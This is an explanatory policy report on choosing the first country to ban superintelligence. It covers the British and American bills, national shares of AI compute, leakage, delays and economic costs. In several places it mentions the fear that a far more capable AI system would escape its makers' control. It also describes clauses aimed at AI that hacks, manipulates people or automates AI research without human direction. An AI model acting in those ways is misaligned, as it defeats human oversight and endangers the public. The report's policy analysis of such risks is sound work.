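# Choosing which country should ban superintelligence first: what a ban costs and what it stops

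## What a national ban would prohibit and why the first country matters

A national ban on superintelligence is a law that forbids anyone in a country to build, and usually to run, AI systems far more capable than people. No country appears to have enacted one by early December 2026. Legislators in the United Kingdom and the United States introduced bills to do so in September, and the people behind both bills want a national ban to lead to an international agreement. Choosing the first country is hard because most of the development happens outside the countries that would give up little by banning it.

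Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, so in practice a ban applies to the work that might lead to it. Most of that work is frontier development, the research and training that produce the most capable AI models of the day. It takes a great deal of compute, the processing capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. A precursor is something that a builder of superintelligence would need but that also has other uses, such as a large data centre or one of today's strongest models.

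People who want a ban fear that a system more capable than its makers would escape their control, and that nobody could reverse the mistake. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Opponents answer that a ban would give up growth, medical advances and security to whoever keeps developing the technology. Narayan (2026), the UK's AI minister, took this view in *Artificial intelligence update*, arguing that Britain should develop the most advanced AI and not watch the next technological revolution "happen elsewhere".

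### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and published its own full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The provisions below come from that draft.

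ControlAI defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can neutralise, displace or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition depends more on a system's power than on how its intelligence compares with a human's. It would exclude a system that outdid every mathematician but posed no threat to the state, though it might cover a much narrower system that was good at disabling military networks.

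Anyone who develops such a system, intentionally or recklessly, would face up to life in prison, as would anyone who intentionally deploys or operates one. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would normally order the destruction of the model and the equipment behind it. A person charged with intentional development could not use good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code as a defence.

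The draft treats precursors less uniformly. Compute stays legal, but the Home Secretary could require large suppliers to keep a register of who gets it, how much, and, as far as they know, for what purpose. Developers would have to take officially prescribed precautions against improving their models' ability to do four things without meaningful human direction: break into computer systems, manipulate people into harmful acts, acquire money, and develop weapons or similarly dangerous technology. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of designing better AI without a person approving each stage, would be a crime with the same penalties as building superintelligence.

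These clauses cover more current work than the bill's title suggests. If a developer's work materially improved one of the four abilities, a court would presume a substantial risk that the work could help bring about superintelligence. Narayan told Parliament in September that the length of hacking tasks frontier models reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, on tests by the government's AI Security Institute. At that pace, nearly every new frontier model would trigger the presumption. The draft would therefore put most frontier development under threat of prosecution, but it would not ban it outright, because prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had failed to consider the risk properly or had taken it unreasonably.

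An offence would occur only if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps took place in the UK. A team in London that designed a model and trained it on computers overseas could therefore still commit an offence, but a company that moved the whole project abroad could not. The law would come into force three months after royal assent, whatever other countries had done by then. Meanwhile, the Home Secretary would have to seek a worldwide prohibition and convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year.

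### The government's refusal and the second reading

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel presented it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers did not think the bill was the "right approach", though they were exploring narrower measures on national security. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement.

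In an answer on 28 September, the UK government restated its preference for having existing regulators deal with most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A ban on development would apply earlier, before there is any use to regulate. But in a letter to a Commons committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) had kept "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

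Narayan also argued that Britain did not need a ban because it effectively had one. He told an audience at the Labour conference that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). The second claim is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating English law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, which is not the same as a prohibition. The first claim matters more for the choice of country, because if Britain could not build superintelligence anyway, a British ban would cost little but also stop little.

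Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on the principle of a bill, on Friday 13 November, but it almost certainly did not get one. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed at least four other private members' bills at the head of that day's business, and such Fridays seldom leave time for bills far down the list. Six days later the Welsh MP Ben Lake was to open a debate that Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber, which would be wrong if MPs had already debated Sobel's bill. A sponsor can name a later Friday for a bill that the House does not reach, but the bill is unlikely to pass without government time. Private members' bills very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* noted.

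Burnham sounded more urgent by the end of the month. On 30 November he told MPs that the day should mark the start of a new conversation about AI, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development. ControlAI's draft would make the more autonomous forms of that practice a crime.

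### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It has two main parts, a permanent ban and a temporary pause. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the ban covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar used a wider definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they issued before the bill. It included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition would have covered a model that only equalled human performance.

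The pause would apply to advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. It would begin immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the corporate death penalty. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

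People disagree about how much of today's AI the permanent ban would cover. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, pointed to a clause that would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, had said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so Schlangen concluded that the bill would outlaw what the leading companies already make. Schlangen is hostile to the bill, but the conclusion relies on the sponsors' own description of current models. If it is right, leading models would remain illegal after the pause ended. Whether a ban should cover precursors depends largely on what would be lost by banning them.

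ABC News reported that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar has begun discussing a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only AI that designs and builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it.

Breese wrote on 8 October that no country had a law specific to superintelligence, though politicians had made proposals in the UK, the EU and the United States. Neither the British nor the American bill has become law since. The next country to pass a ban will therefore be the first, and will have to act before it knows whether others will do the same.

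### The dilemma

Arvia and Belmark are two hypothetical countries. Arvia hosts 0.5% of the world's frontier development, all of it in one small company, and would lose almost nothing by banning it. Belmark hosts 70%, and a ban would close down the main business of several of its largest firms. Belmark might also lose its lead, meaning the time the second-placed country needs to match its present models.

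Leakage is the share of banned work that restarts in other countries or is replaced by work there. If leakage is one half for both countries, Arvia's ban ends 0.25% of the world's frontier development and Belmark's ends 35%, or 140 times as much. Belmark's ban could therefore slow the work far more, but its parliament has the strongest reasons to refuse one, while Arvia's could pass a ban with little harm to the country.

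Comparing effect with cost does not solve the problem. If Belmark's ban also cost 140 times as much as Arvia's, the two would be equally good value. But Arvia's would let 99.75% of frontier development continue, and one successful developer is enough to create superintelligence.

Arvia's ban could matter more through its influence on other countries. Suppose it raised the chance of a ban in Belmark by one percentage point. One percent of 35% is 0.35%, so in expectation this influence would stop more than Arvia's ban stopped at home. The one percentage point is an invented figure, and the true one could be zero. Campaigners make a similar argument for starting in a country like Britain. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic prohibition as "a first step toward an international agreement", and Sobel wants AI safety to form part of the G20 presidency because he thinks delay in international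 talks makes losing control of AI more likely.

Few real candidates are as clear-cut as Arvia and Belmark. Several are middle cases, countries outside the United States and China whose ban could still affect frontier development. Some host developers or data centres. Others hold a chokepoint, a stage of chip production that one or a few countries control and others cannot soon replace. A ban in one of these countries might affect a good deal of frontier development even if the country hosts hardly any.

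To compare candidates, a chooser needs three estimates for each:

- The direct effect is the frontier development that the ban ends, after subtracting what moves abroad. National shares of compute give a starting point, and leakage then reduces the figure.
- The cost is what the country gives up by banning alone, including income, the use of better models and any lead it holds. It depends heavily on the treatment of precursors, since giving up a system that nobody has built is much cheaper than giving up models already in use.
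- The follow-on effect is the change in other countries' policies that the ban causes. It can be negative, for instance if a rival government responds by subsidising the developers who leave.

The wording of the law can change both what the first country gives up and what its ban stops. A conditional ban takes effect only when specified other countries, or enough of them, have joined. The first country gives up much less under such a ban, but the ban stops nothing until the others join.

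## Estimating what one country's ban would stop

The direct effect of a ban depends on leakage and on the country's share of frontier development, but no organisation publishes that share. The nearest substitutes count chips by location and by owner, and models by their authors' country. These measures put the United States well ahead and China second. They are much less useful for ranking the countries below them, which include most of the plausible first movers.

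### Three measures of a country's share

Most advanced AI chips cross a border after manufacture, so customs records roughly show where they end up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself (figures from 27 October 2026). The method works because companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a news report on the data (何, 2026). The American share of new compute was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker types.

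A chip's location does not show who is using it or for what. Smuggling also makes it harder to tell where chips are. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports. Older estimates of each country's share of AI computing power warrant more caution. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) gives the United States 75%, China 15% and the EU less than 5%. The first two figures match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the Chinese entries in similar data as lower bounds because the data include only systems that researchers could verify.

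The second measure is the number of notable AI models from each country. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), lists 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the UK. A model counts towards a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it belongs to an institution based there, so a joint project can count towards more than one country. Researchers pick the models by hand, based on advances in the state of the art, historical significance or high citation counts.

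This count gives a small model the same weight as the most expensive model of the year, which is probably the main reason China has nearly a third of the models with about a tenth of the compute. If models are weighted by the compute used to train them, the United States and China account for nearly all of the total, as Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* showed with a selection of notable models. South Korea's five models account for almost none of it.

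Ownership is the third measure. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The American share is higher, since other American companies own chips too. The 71% is close to the 72% for location only by coincidence. American companies own data centres abroad, and *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes American-designed chips spreading through Latin America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

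The ownership figures come from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and they are least reliable for China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* groups all mainland Chinese buyers together and leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimated that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 were equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a standard unit for comparing AI chips. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China.

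The table compares the three measures. The model percentages are shares of the 95 notable models released in 2025, and they don't sum to exactly 100% because of the double counting.

| Country | Compute located there, since 2022 | Notable models, 2025 | Compute owned by its companies, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 50 (53%) | at least 71% |
| China | about 10% | 30 (32%) | part of the other 29% |
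| South Korea | part of the other 18% | 5 (5%) | part of the other 29% |
| Canada | part of the other 18% | 1 (1%) | part of the other 29% |
| France | part of the other 18% | 1 (1%) | part of the other 29% |
| United Kingdom | part of the other 18% | 1 (1%) | part of the other 29% |

For a country like France or Canada, the entry for location should be a range from close to zero to a few per cent. Frontier training needs large sites, and these countries have few. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less compute than a single American site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana.

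All three measures include much more than frontier development. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone used perhaps 10% to 15%. The compute that these five didn't use went to work such as ranking social media posts, generating images and running older models for customers. A ban on frontier development would not stop most of this work.

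All five developers have American parent companies. If they do most of the world's frontier development, the American share of it is probably above 72%, and the share of almost every middle case is probably lower than an estimate based on its data centres. For example, a country could host 3% of the world's AI chips without hosting any frontier development.

### When researchers, chips and owners sit in different countries

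Three governments could each believe that they host the whole of the same laboratory. Suppose its researchers work in country A and train their models on chips in country B, and a parent company in country C owns both the laboratory and the chips. Counting by the chips' location assigns all the work to B, and counting by ownership assigns it to C. Stanford's rule assigns it to A, or to A and C if somebody at headquarters signs the paper.

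If A bans the work, the parent can give the project to a team in another office, but it loses the researchers who will not move. If B bans it, the researchers keep their jobs and look for other chips to rent. A ban in C could end the project if the law covers what C's companies do abroad, but the researchers might then leave and find another backer.

Real cases are nearly as complicated. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they used remotely. The customs data count those chips towards the countries where they are located, while the models count as Chinese. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is in California. The Stanford count seems to credit most of DeepMind's work to the United States, since it lists only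 one notable model for the UK in 2025 and 12 for Google.

The same split exists in the rest of the industry. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements and recorded which countries took part in each. Companies based in Switzerland supply nine of them, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while activity for four takes place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a company's home country nor the location of an activity is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

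If only territory counts, Switzerland has a single place in the whole chain, so a Swiss law about activity on Swiss soil would reach much less than one about Swiss companies. The measure of a country's share should therefore match the law. Location is the right starting point for a ban on running certain data centres, and headquarters for a ban that binds companies wherever they operate. The territorial test in ControlAI's draft counts staff and chips in the UK, regardless of the parent company's nationality. Where the law's wording is still open, it is safer to calculate with both a low and a high share than to pick one.

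### From share to direct effect

The formula is short:

direct effect = share × (1 − leakage)

If a country hosts 10% of the world's frontier development and 20% of that work reappears abroad (the leakage rate), its ban stops 10% × 0.8, or 8%, of the world's total. The table gives the result for a small host, a medium-sized one and a country with the American share of compute. The leakage rates of 20% and 80% are assumptions, chosen to be far apart. No country has banned AI development, so nobody has measured leakage from such a ban.

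| Share of frontier development | Direct effect at 20% leakage | Direct effect at 80% leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 72% | 57.6% | 14.4% |

Switching between the two leakage rates changes each result by a factor of four but seldom changes the order of the countries. Leakage from the largest host would have to exceed 89% before its ban stopped less than the middling country's ban does with 20% leakage. Better enforcement cannot raise the smallest country's direct effect above 1%.

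Leakage also tends to fall as the banning country's share of frontier development rises, because other countries have more work to replace. If compute is a fair guide to frontier development, other countries would need to expand their compute by less than 1% to replace four-fifths of the work stopped by a ban in a country with 1% of the world's compute. To replace four-fifths of the American work, they would have to triple their compute, on top of any growth they had already planned. Leakage of 80% is therefore easy to believe for a small country but hard to believe for the United States in the first year or so. Because other countries need time to expand, any estimate of leakage should state the period it covers.

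### What drives leakage

Researchers can move abroad, and a company with offices in several countries may not need to move anybody to continue the work. But immigration rules and family ties make moving harder. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017. China has kept more of its own researchers, and the share of top AI researchers working there more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, according to an analysis that TIME cited. If a country that attracts foreign researchers banned superintelligence, many of them might go home, and some would continue the work there.

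The people who leave also need chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expected chip production to limit the growth of AI compute for at least another year. Few companies have large idle clusters, so a laboratory that lost its chips would struggle to replace them quickly. But if a banned developer stops buying chips, other buyers will get them, including some of its rivals.

A rich laboratory can also take capacity from less profitable uses, since more than half of the world's AI compute is used for something other than frontier development. Anthropic did something similar this year when it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another. The price was up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. A laboratory with that much money could probably also bid for capacity abroad, if the host government allowed it.

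New sites take longer, and how long varies greatly by country. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy built a financial model of data centres and found that how quickly a centre could start running mattered more than electricity prices or tax breaks. In their model, a year's delay cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. The United States and the United Arab Emirates ranked highest and Germany last. A company that left one country would probably favour countries that could connect it to power soon.

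A ban cannot recall models that a country's developers have already published. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lets anyone download its models, and Bresnick noted that at least 16 companies based outside China offered its latest one. If China banned frontier development, those companies could keep running the model, and other developers could train it further. Methods spread less freely than finished models. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, 80 of which were released without their training code, so a foreign developer that downloaded a strong model would often have to work out how to build the next one.

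Governments can reduce leakage with rules that apply to their companies, citizens or technology abroad. The United States has the most scope to do this because American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres. In November 2026 its Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely outside China, as Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have done. It is too early to know how well the rule works. A small country could prosecute citizens who joined a banned project overseas, or fine a company with assets at home, but it would have little power over a foreign parent company.

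### Leakage in other fields

Climate policy offers the best-studied comparison. Carbon leakage is the rise in foreign emissions that a country's climate policy causes, as a percentage of the cut at home. In *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled 25 modelling studies. Most estimates fell between 5% and 25%, with an average of 14%. When the models included a charge on the carbon in imports, the average fell to 6%. These figures are projections from economic models, not observations of factories moving.

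An AI ban would probably cause more leakage than a carbon price. A company can often pay a carbon price and stay, but a ban leaves a developer no reason to stay. A developer can also move more easily than a cement works, because its main assets are people and files. But the shortage of advanced chips limits how fast anyone can rebuild, and a government can monitor a few very large data centres more easily than thousands of factories. Overall, the 20% rate in the table above is optimistic for most countries, though perhaps not for the United States.

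The climate studies also describe how, when one group of countries burns less coal, the world price falls and other countries burn more, even if no factory moves. The same could happen with chips. An American ban would free a huge supply of chips for buyers elsewhere unless it also restricted exports, as Sanders and Casar propose.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet smuggled chips may make up a third of China's compute. This shows that a determined buyer can get round a rule on physical goods on a large scale, even when a government as powerful as the United States enforces it. The leakage rate can't be calculated from this case, because nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls.

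### Why a share is not a delay

The delay from a ban depends on how fast the remaining compute grows, so a direct effect of 8% doesn't mean that superintelligence arrives 8% more slowly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If a ban removes a fraction *s* of the compute behind frontier development and the rest keeps growing at that pace, the rest will reach the old total after ln(1/(1 − *s*)) ÷ ln(3.3) years.

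The remainder would make up for a direct effect of 0.8% in two and a half days, 8% in just under four weeks, and 57.6%, the American case with low leakage, in a little under nine months. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that slower rate, the American case would take about eleven months.

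These figures measure how long compute takes to recover, which may differ a great deal from the delay to the most capable models. If a ban closes only developers that trail the leader, that delay is close to zero, whatever the country's share of compute. If the ban closes the leaders, the next developer has to catch up to them first. Chinese models trail American ones by several months or more, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, so an American ban could delay the most capable models for longer than compute takes to recover.

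A country can also be far behind in total compute and still have enough for one large training run. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* made this argument about China when the leading American runs used roughly 100,000 chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) found that a single training run is harder to affect with export controls than a whole industry. But CSIS expected a frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if the trend continued. A country's share of total compute would then matter more, because fewer countries could gather enough chips in one place.

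When choosing a country, the most useful thing to know about its share of AI development is whether that share includes a developer at or near the frontier. Of two countries with 5% each, one might host dozens of companies that adapt other people's models, while the other hosts a laboratory whose discoveries the leading developers depend on.

### Closing a refuge

A country with no AI laboratories has a share of zero, so the formula gives its ban no direct effect. The ban can still matter if developers would otherwise move there after another country's ban, because it reduces the leakage from that other ban.

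In the earlier example, Belmark has 70% of frontier development and leakage is 50%, so its ban ends 35% of frontier development. Suppose that a fifth of the leaking work would go to a third country, Corland, which has no laboratories but plenty of power and land. If Corland bans frontier development before Belmark does, half of the work that would have gone there moves to other countries instead, and the other half never restarts. Leakage from Belmark then falls to 45%, and the direct effect of its ban rises to 38.5%.

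Corland's ban adds 3.5 percentage points, far more than a country with a 1% share could stop at home, but only if Belmark later bans superintelligence too. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected gain is 0.175 points, a little less than the 0.25 points that Arvia, the small host, is certain to achieve. The value of a refuge country's ban therefore depends on how likely a major host is to pass one later.

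A plausible refuge for developers avoiding a ban can supply power quickly, has a government that welcomes foreign developers, and can get chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found that if American projects ran a year late, the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India would be more attractive places to build. Epoch AI's 2025 list of planned sites included a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, up to 3 gigawatts in South Korea, and 1 gigawatt each in France and India. Developers may never finish some of these, but the list gives an idea of where large projects could go.

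If Finland alone passed a ban, a departing company would probably go to another country without one. A ban has more effect as more of these countries pass their own, because fewer places remain to take the displaced work. In the Belmark example, Corland's ban would have cut leakage by ten points instead of five if the work could not have moved elsewhere.

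## Estimating what a ban would cost the country

Most of the cost to a country that bans superintelligence alone comes from four kinds of loss:

- Investment and output: data centres that nobody builds, and the income people would have earned from building and running them.
- Future benefits: growth, medicines and other gains from AI that the country never gets, or gets later.
- Access: foreign AI that people in the country may no longer use, or that its makers stop offering there.
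- Retaliation: tariffs or other penalties from trading partners whose companies the ban harms.

A country with a large military also has to count any strategic loss, which matters most for the United States and China.

The United States would mainly lose investment, profits and future growth. A country that imports nearly all its AI has little investment to lose, so lost access to foreign AI and retaliation probably make up most of its cost. Official statistics allow a rough estimate of lost investment for the United States. Estimates of the other costs depend on guesses about the future, but writing those guesses down is better than leaving the costs out.

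### American investment and output

In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated that America's biggest technology companies would spend about $670 billion on compute clusters that year, or 2% of US GDP. By late October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone planned capital spending of $720–740 billion for the year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

These totals overstate what a ban would cost the country, because they include data centres abroad, as well as buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) counts only AI-related construction, computing hardware and networking equipment in the United States. These came to about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. If $670 billion is 2% of GDP, 0.8% is roughly $270 billion a year.

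Much of this money pays for equipment made abroad. When an American company buys a $30,000 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000, so GDP doesn't change. If a ban stops the purchase, the company goes without the server, but no American loses work making it.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen, estimates AI's contribution to growth after subtracting these imports. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), the paper found that AI-related spending added 0.73 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. In the previous quarter, it added only 0.14 points, because imports offset 0.61 of the 0.75 points it would otherwise have added. These net figures still overstate AI's contribution because they include ordinary office computers and all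 kinds of software.

Other estimates differ widely, and imports explain much of the gap. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculated that technology investment, before subtracting imports, accounted for about half of American growth over the year to mid-2026. Gizmodo reported that Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, thought AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025, partly because so much of the equipment was imported. Figures net of imports are therefore better for estimating what a ban would cost.

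Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reported an analysts' estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter, when companies were hurrying to buy before new tariffs in December. That figure is not a cost of AI, because a ban that stopped those imports would also have removed the matching investment and so would not have added 1.5 points to growth.

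A contribution to growth also measures only the increase in AI spending. If a ban ended that spending, the country would lose all of it, so the 0.8% of GDP is a better starting point than the 0.73 points.

Revenue is harder to use, because adding up companies' revenues counts some money twice. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at current prices, or about $2.4 billion a year. Developers earn more by selling access to the models that run on those chips, but part of that money goes to the data centre as rent. The $15 billion a year that Anthropic may pay for xAI's chips, for example, would be revenue for xAI and a cost for Anthropic. The country's loss is closer to the wages and profits along the chain that depend on banned work. A developer that can still sell its present models keeps most of its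 revenue at first.

### What would end and what would shift

Most AI chips are used for something other than frontier development, and the same chip can usually do either. If the United States banned frontier training, the owner of a data centre could rent its chips to companies that run existing models or rank social media posts. Rents would fall because so much capacity would come onto the market at once. If they fell by a quarter, a 100-megawatt centre would lose $600 million of its $2.4 billion annual revenue. Its customers would save most of that $600 million, so if they were American too, the country as a whole would lose much less than the owner.

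Builders and electricians could also move to other work. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) argues that the AI boom is taking workers and equipment away from other investment. Spending on buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and businesses in parts of the country cannot find construction workers. Housing investment fell at a 3.3% annual rate in the third quarter, a decline that *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) also links to data centres. If data-centre building stopped, some of the workers would build houses and factories instead, though perhaps not in the same towns or the same year.

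The table below gives rough first-year losses for three possible American bans. It starts from AI investment of 0.8% of GDP and assumes that half of that money is spent on imports. In the Federal Reserve economists' figures, imports offset about 80% of the gross contribution in late 2025 and 40% in early 2026, so half lies between the two. The table also assumes that half of the affected American workers and equipment move to other uses within the year.

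| What the law bans | AI investment that ends | American output lost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| All new AI data centres | All of it (0.8% of GDP) | 0.2% of GDP, or $67 billion |
| Frontier training | A quarter (0.2% of GDP) | 0.05% of GDP, or $17 billion |
| Superintelligence only | A tenth (0.08% of GDP) | 0.02% of GDP, or $7 billion |

The quarter and the tenth are guesses. A quarter seems reasonable for frontier training because the largest developers use less than half of all AI compute, and some of that serves customers. If the true share is a half, the loss doubles. A temporary pause would cost less than a permanent ban, since a one-year delay lowers a data centre's lifetime value by only about 5.5% in Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's model.

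Share prices could matter more than anything in the table. Many American households own shares, and they spend more when their shares go up. *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), from the economics blog Econbrowser, estimates that GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth only kept pace with inflation in 2026. That would take a fall of about 7% in share prices over the second half of the year. The lost GDP would be more than $200 billion, three times the loss the table gives for a ban on new data centres.

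A ban that frightened investors could cause a fall of that size or larger. The Federal Reserve could offset some of it by keeping interest rates lower than it otherwise would. It may have room to do so. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported inflation of 3.8% and an economy strong enough for the Fed to consider raising rates. In that situation, weaker demand could make a rate rise unnecessary.

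### Future benefits and access to foreign AI

Over a decade or more, lost growth could cost far more than lost construction. Suppose further progress in frontier AI would add half a percentage point a year to American growth, and a ban would remove half of that. After ten years, GDP would be about 2.5% lower than without the ban, a loss of more than $800 billion a year at today's prices and GDP.

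The half point is an assumption, and the evidence so far is also consistent with a much smaller or much larger number. Soto and colleagues report that experiments consistently find productivity gains when people use AI for particular tasks, but productivity in the industries most exposed to AI has not clearly departed from its earlier trend. They point out that gains from past technologies arrived years after the investment, so the lack of a visible effect in 2026 is weak evidence about the effect in 2036.

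Three adjustments bring the estimate closer to what a first mover would lose. First, some benefits cross borders. If a foreign developer's AI finds a new drug, patients in the banning country can still buy it, and the country loses only the profit from discovering it. Second, benefits that depend on superintelligence itself have to be multiplied by the chance that its makers could control it. Someone who thinks catastrophe is the most likely result will set that chance low, and may count giving up superintelligence as a gain. The third adjustment increases the first mover's net loss, because if other countries carry on, it gives up its share of the profits and still bears most of the risk.

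People would lose access to foreign AI only if the law covered use as well as development. A law against development alone would let them subscribe to any model on the world market. The British and American bills would also restrict use.

One can estimate this cost by comparing the best model people could legally use with the best one available elsewhere. If businesses in Arvia, the small host, gained 1% of GDP from foreign AI and the best legal model provided nine-tenths of that gain, the ban would cost Arvia 0.1% of GDP. In the first year, the best model in the world might still be legal, so the cost would be zero. The cost would grow as foreign models improved and the legal limit stayed the same.

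Developers might also leave a small market before they had to. The maximum fine in ControlAI's draft is a tenth of worldwide turnover, which would exceed three years of British revenue for a company that made 3% of its sales in Britain. A cautious company might withdraw any model near the limit rather than argue about it in court. In Arvia's case, the loss could then approach the full 1%. A clear threshold, or a way to get a ruling in advance, would make this less likely.

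### Banning superintelligence but not its precursors

ControlAI wants countries to ban superintelligence even if they must act alone, but opposes a unilateral American ban on new data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour explain the group's position by distinguishing superintelligence from its precursors. They argue that nobody could control superintelligence and that it would threaten the government of whichever country built it, so a country that renounces it gives up nothing worth having.

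Precursors are different because armies, scientists and programmers already rely on them. If the United States alone stopped building data centres, it would give up military and economic strength in the hope that China would follow. Leahy and Alfour call this "unilateral disarmament" and would restrict precursors only through a conditional international agreement.

They also doubt that a data-centre ban would stop superintelligence. Developers could use their existing data centres, build new ones abroad, or spend the money on better algorithms. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that training the early language model GPT-2 may originally have cost about $43,000. An equivalent model now costs about $73 to train.

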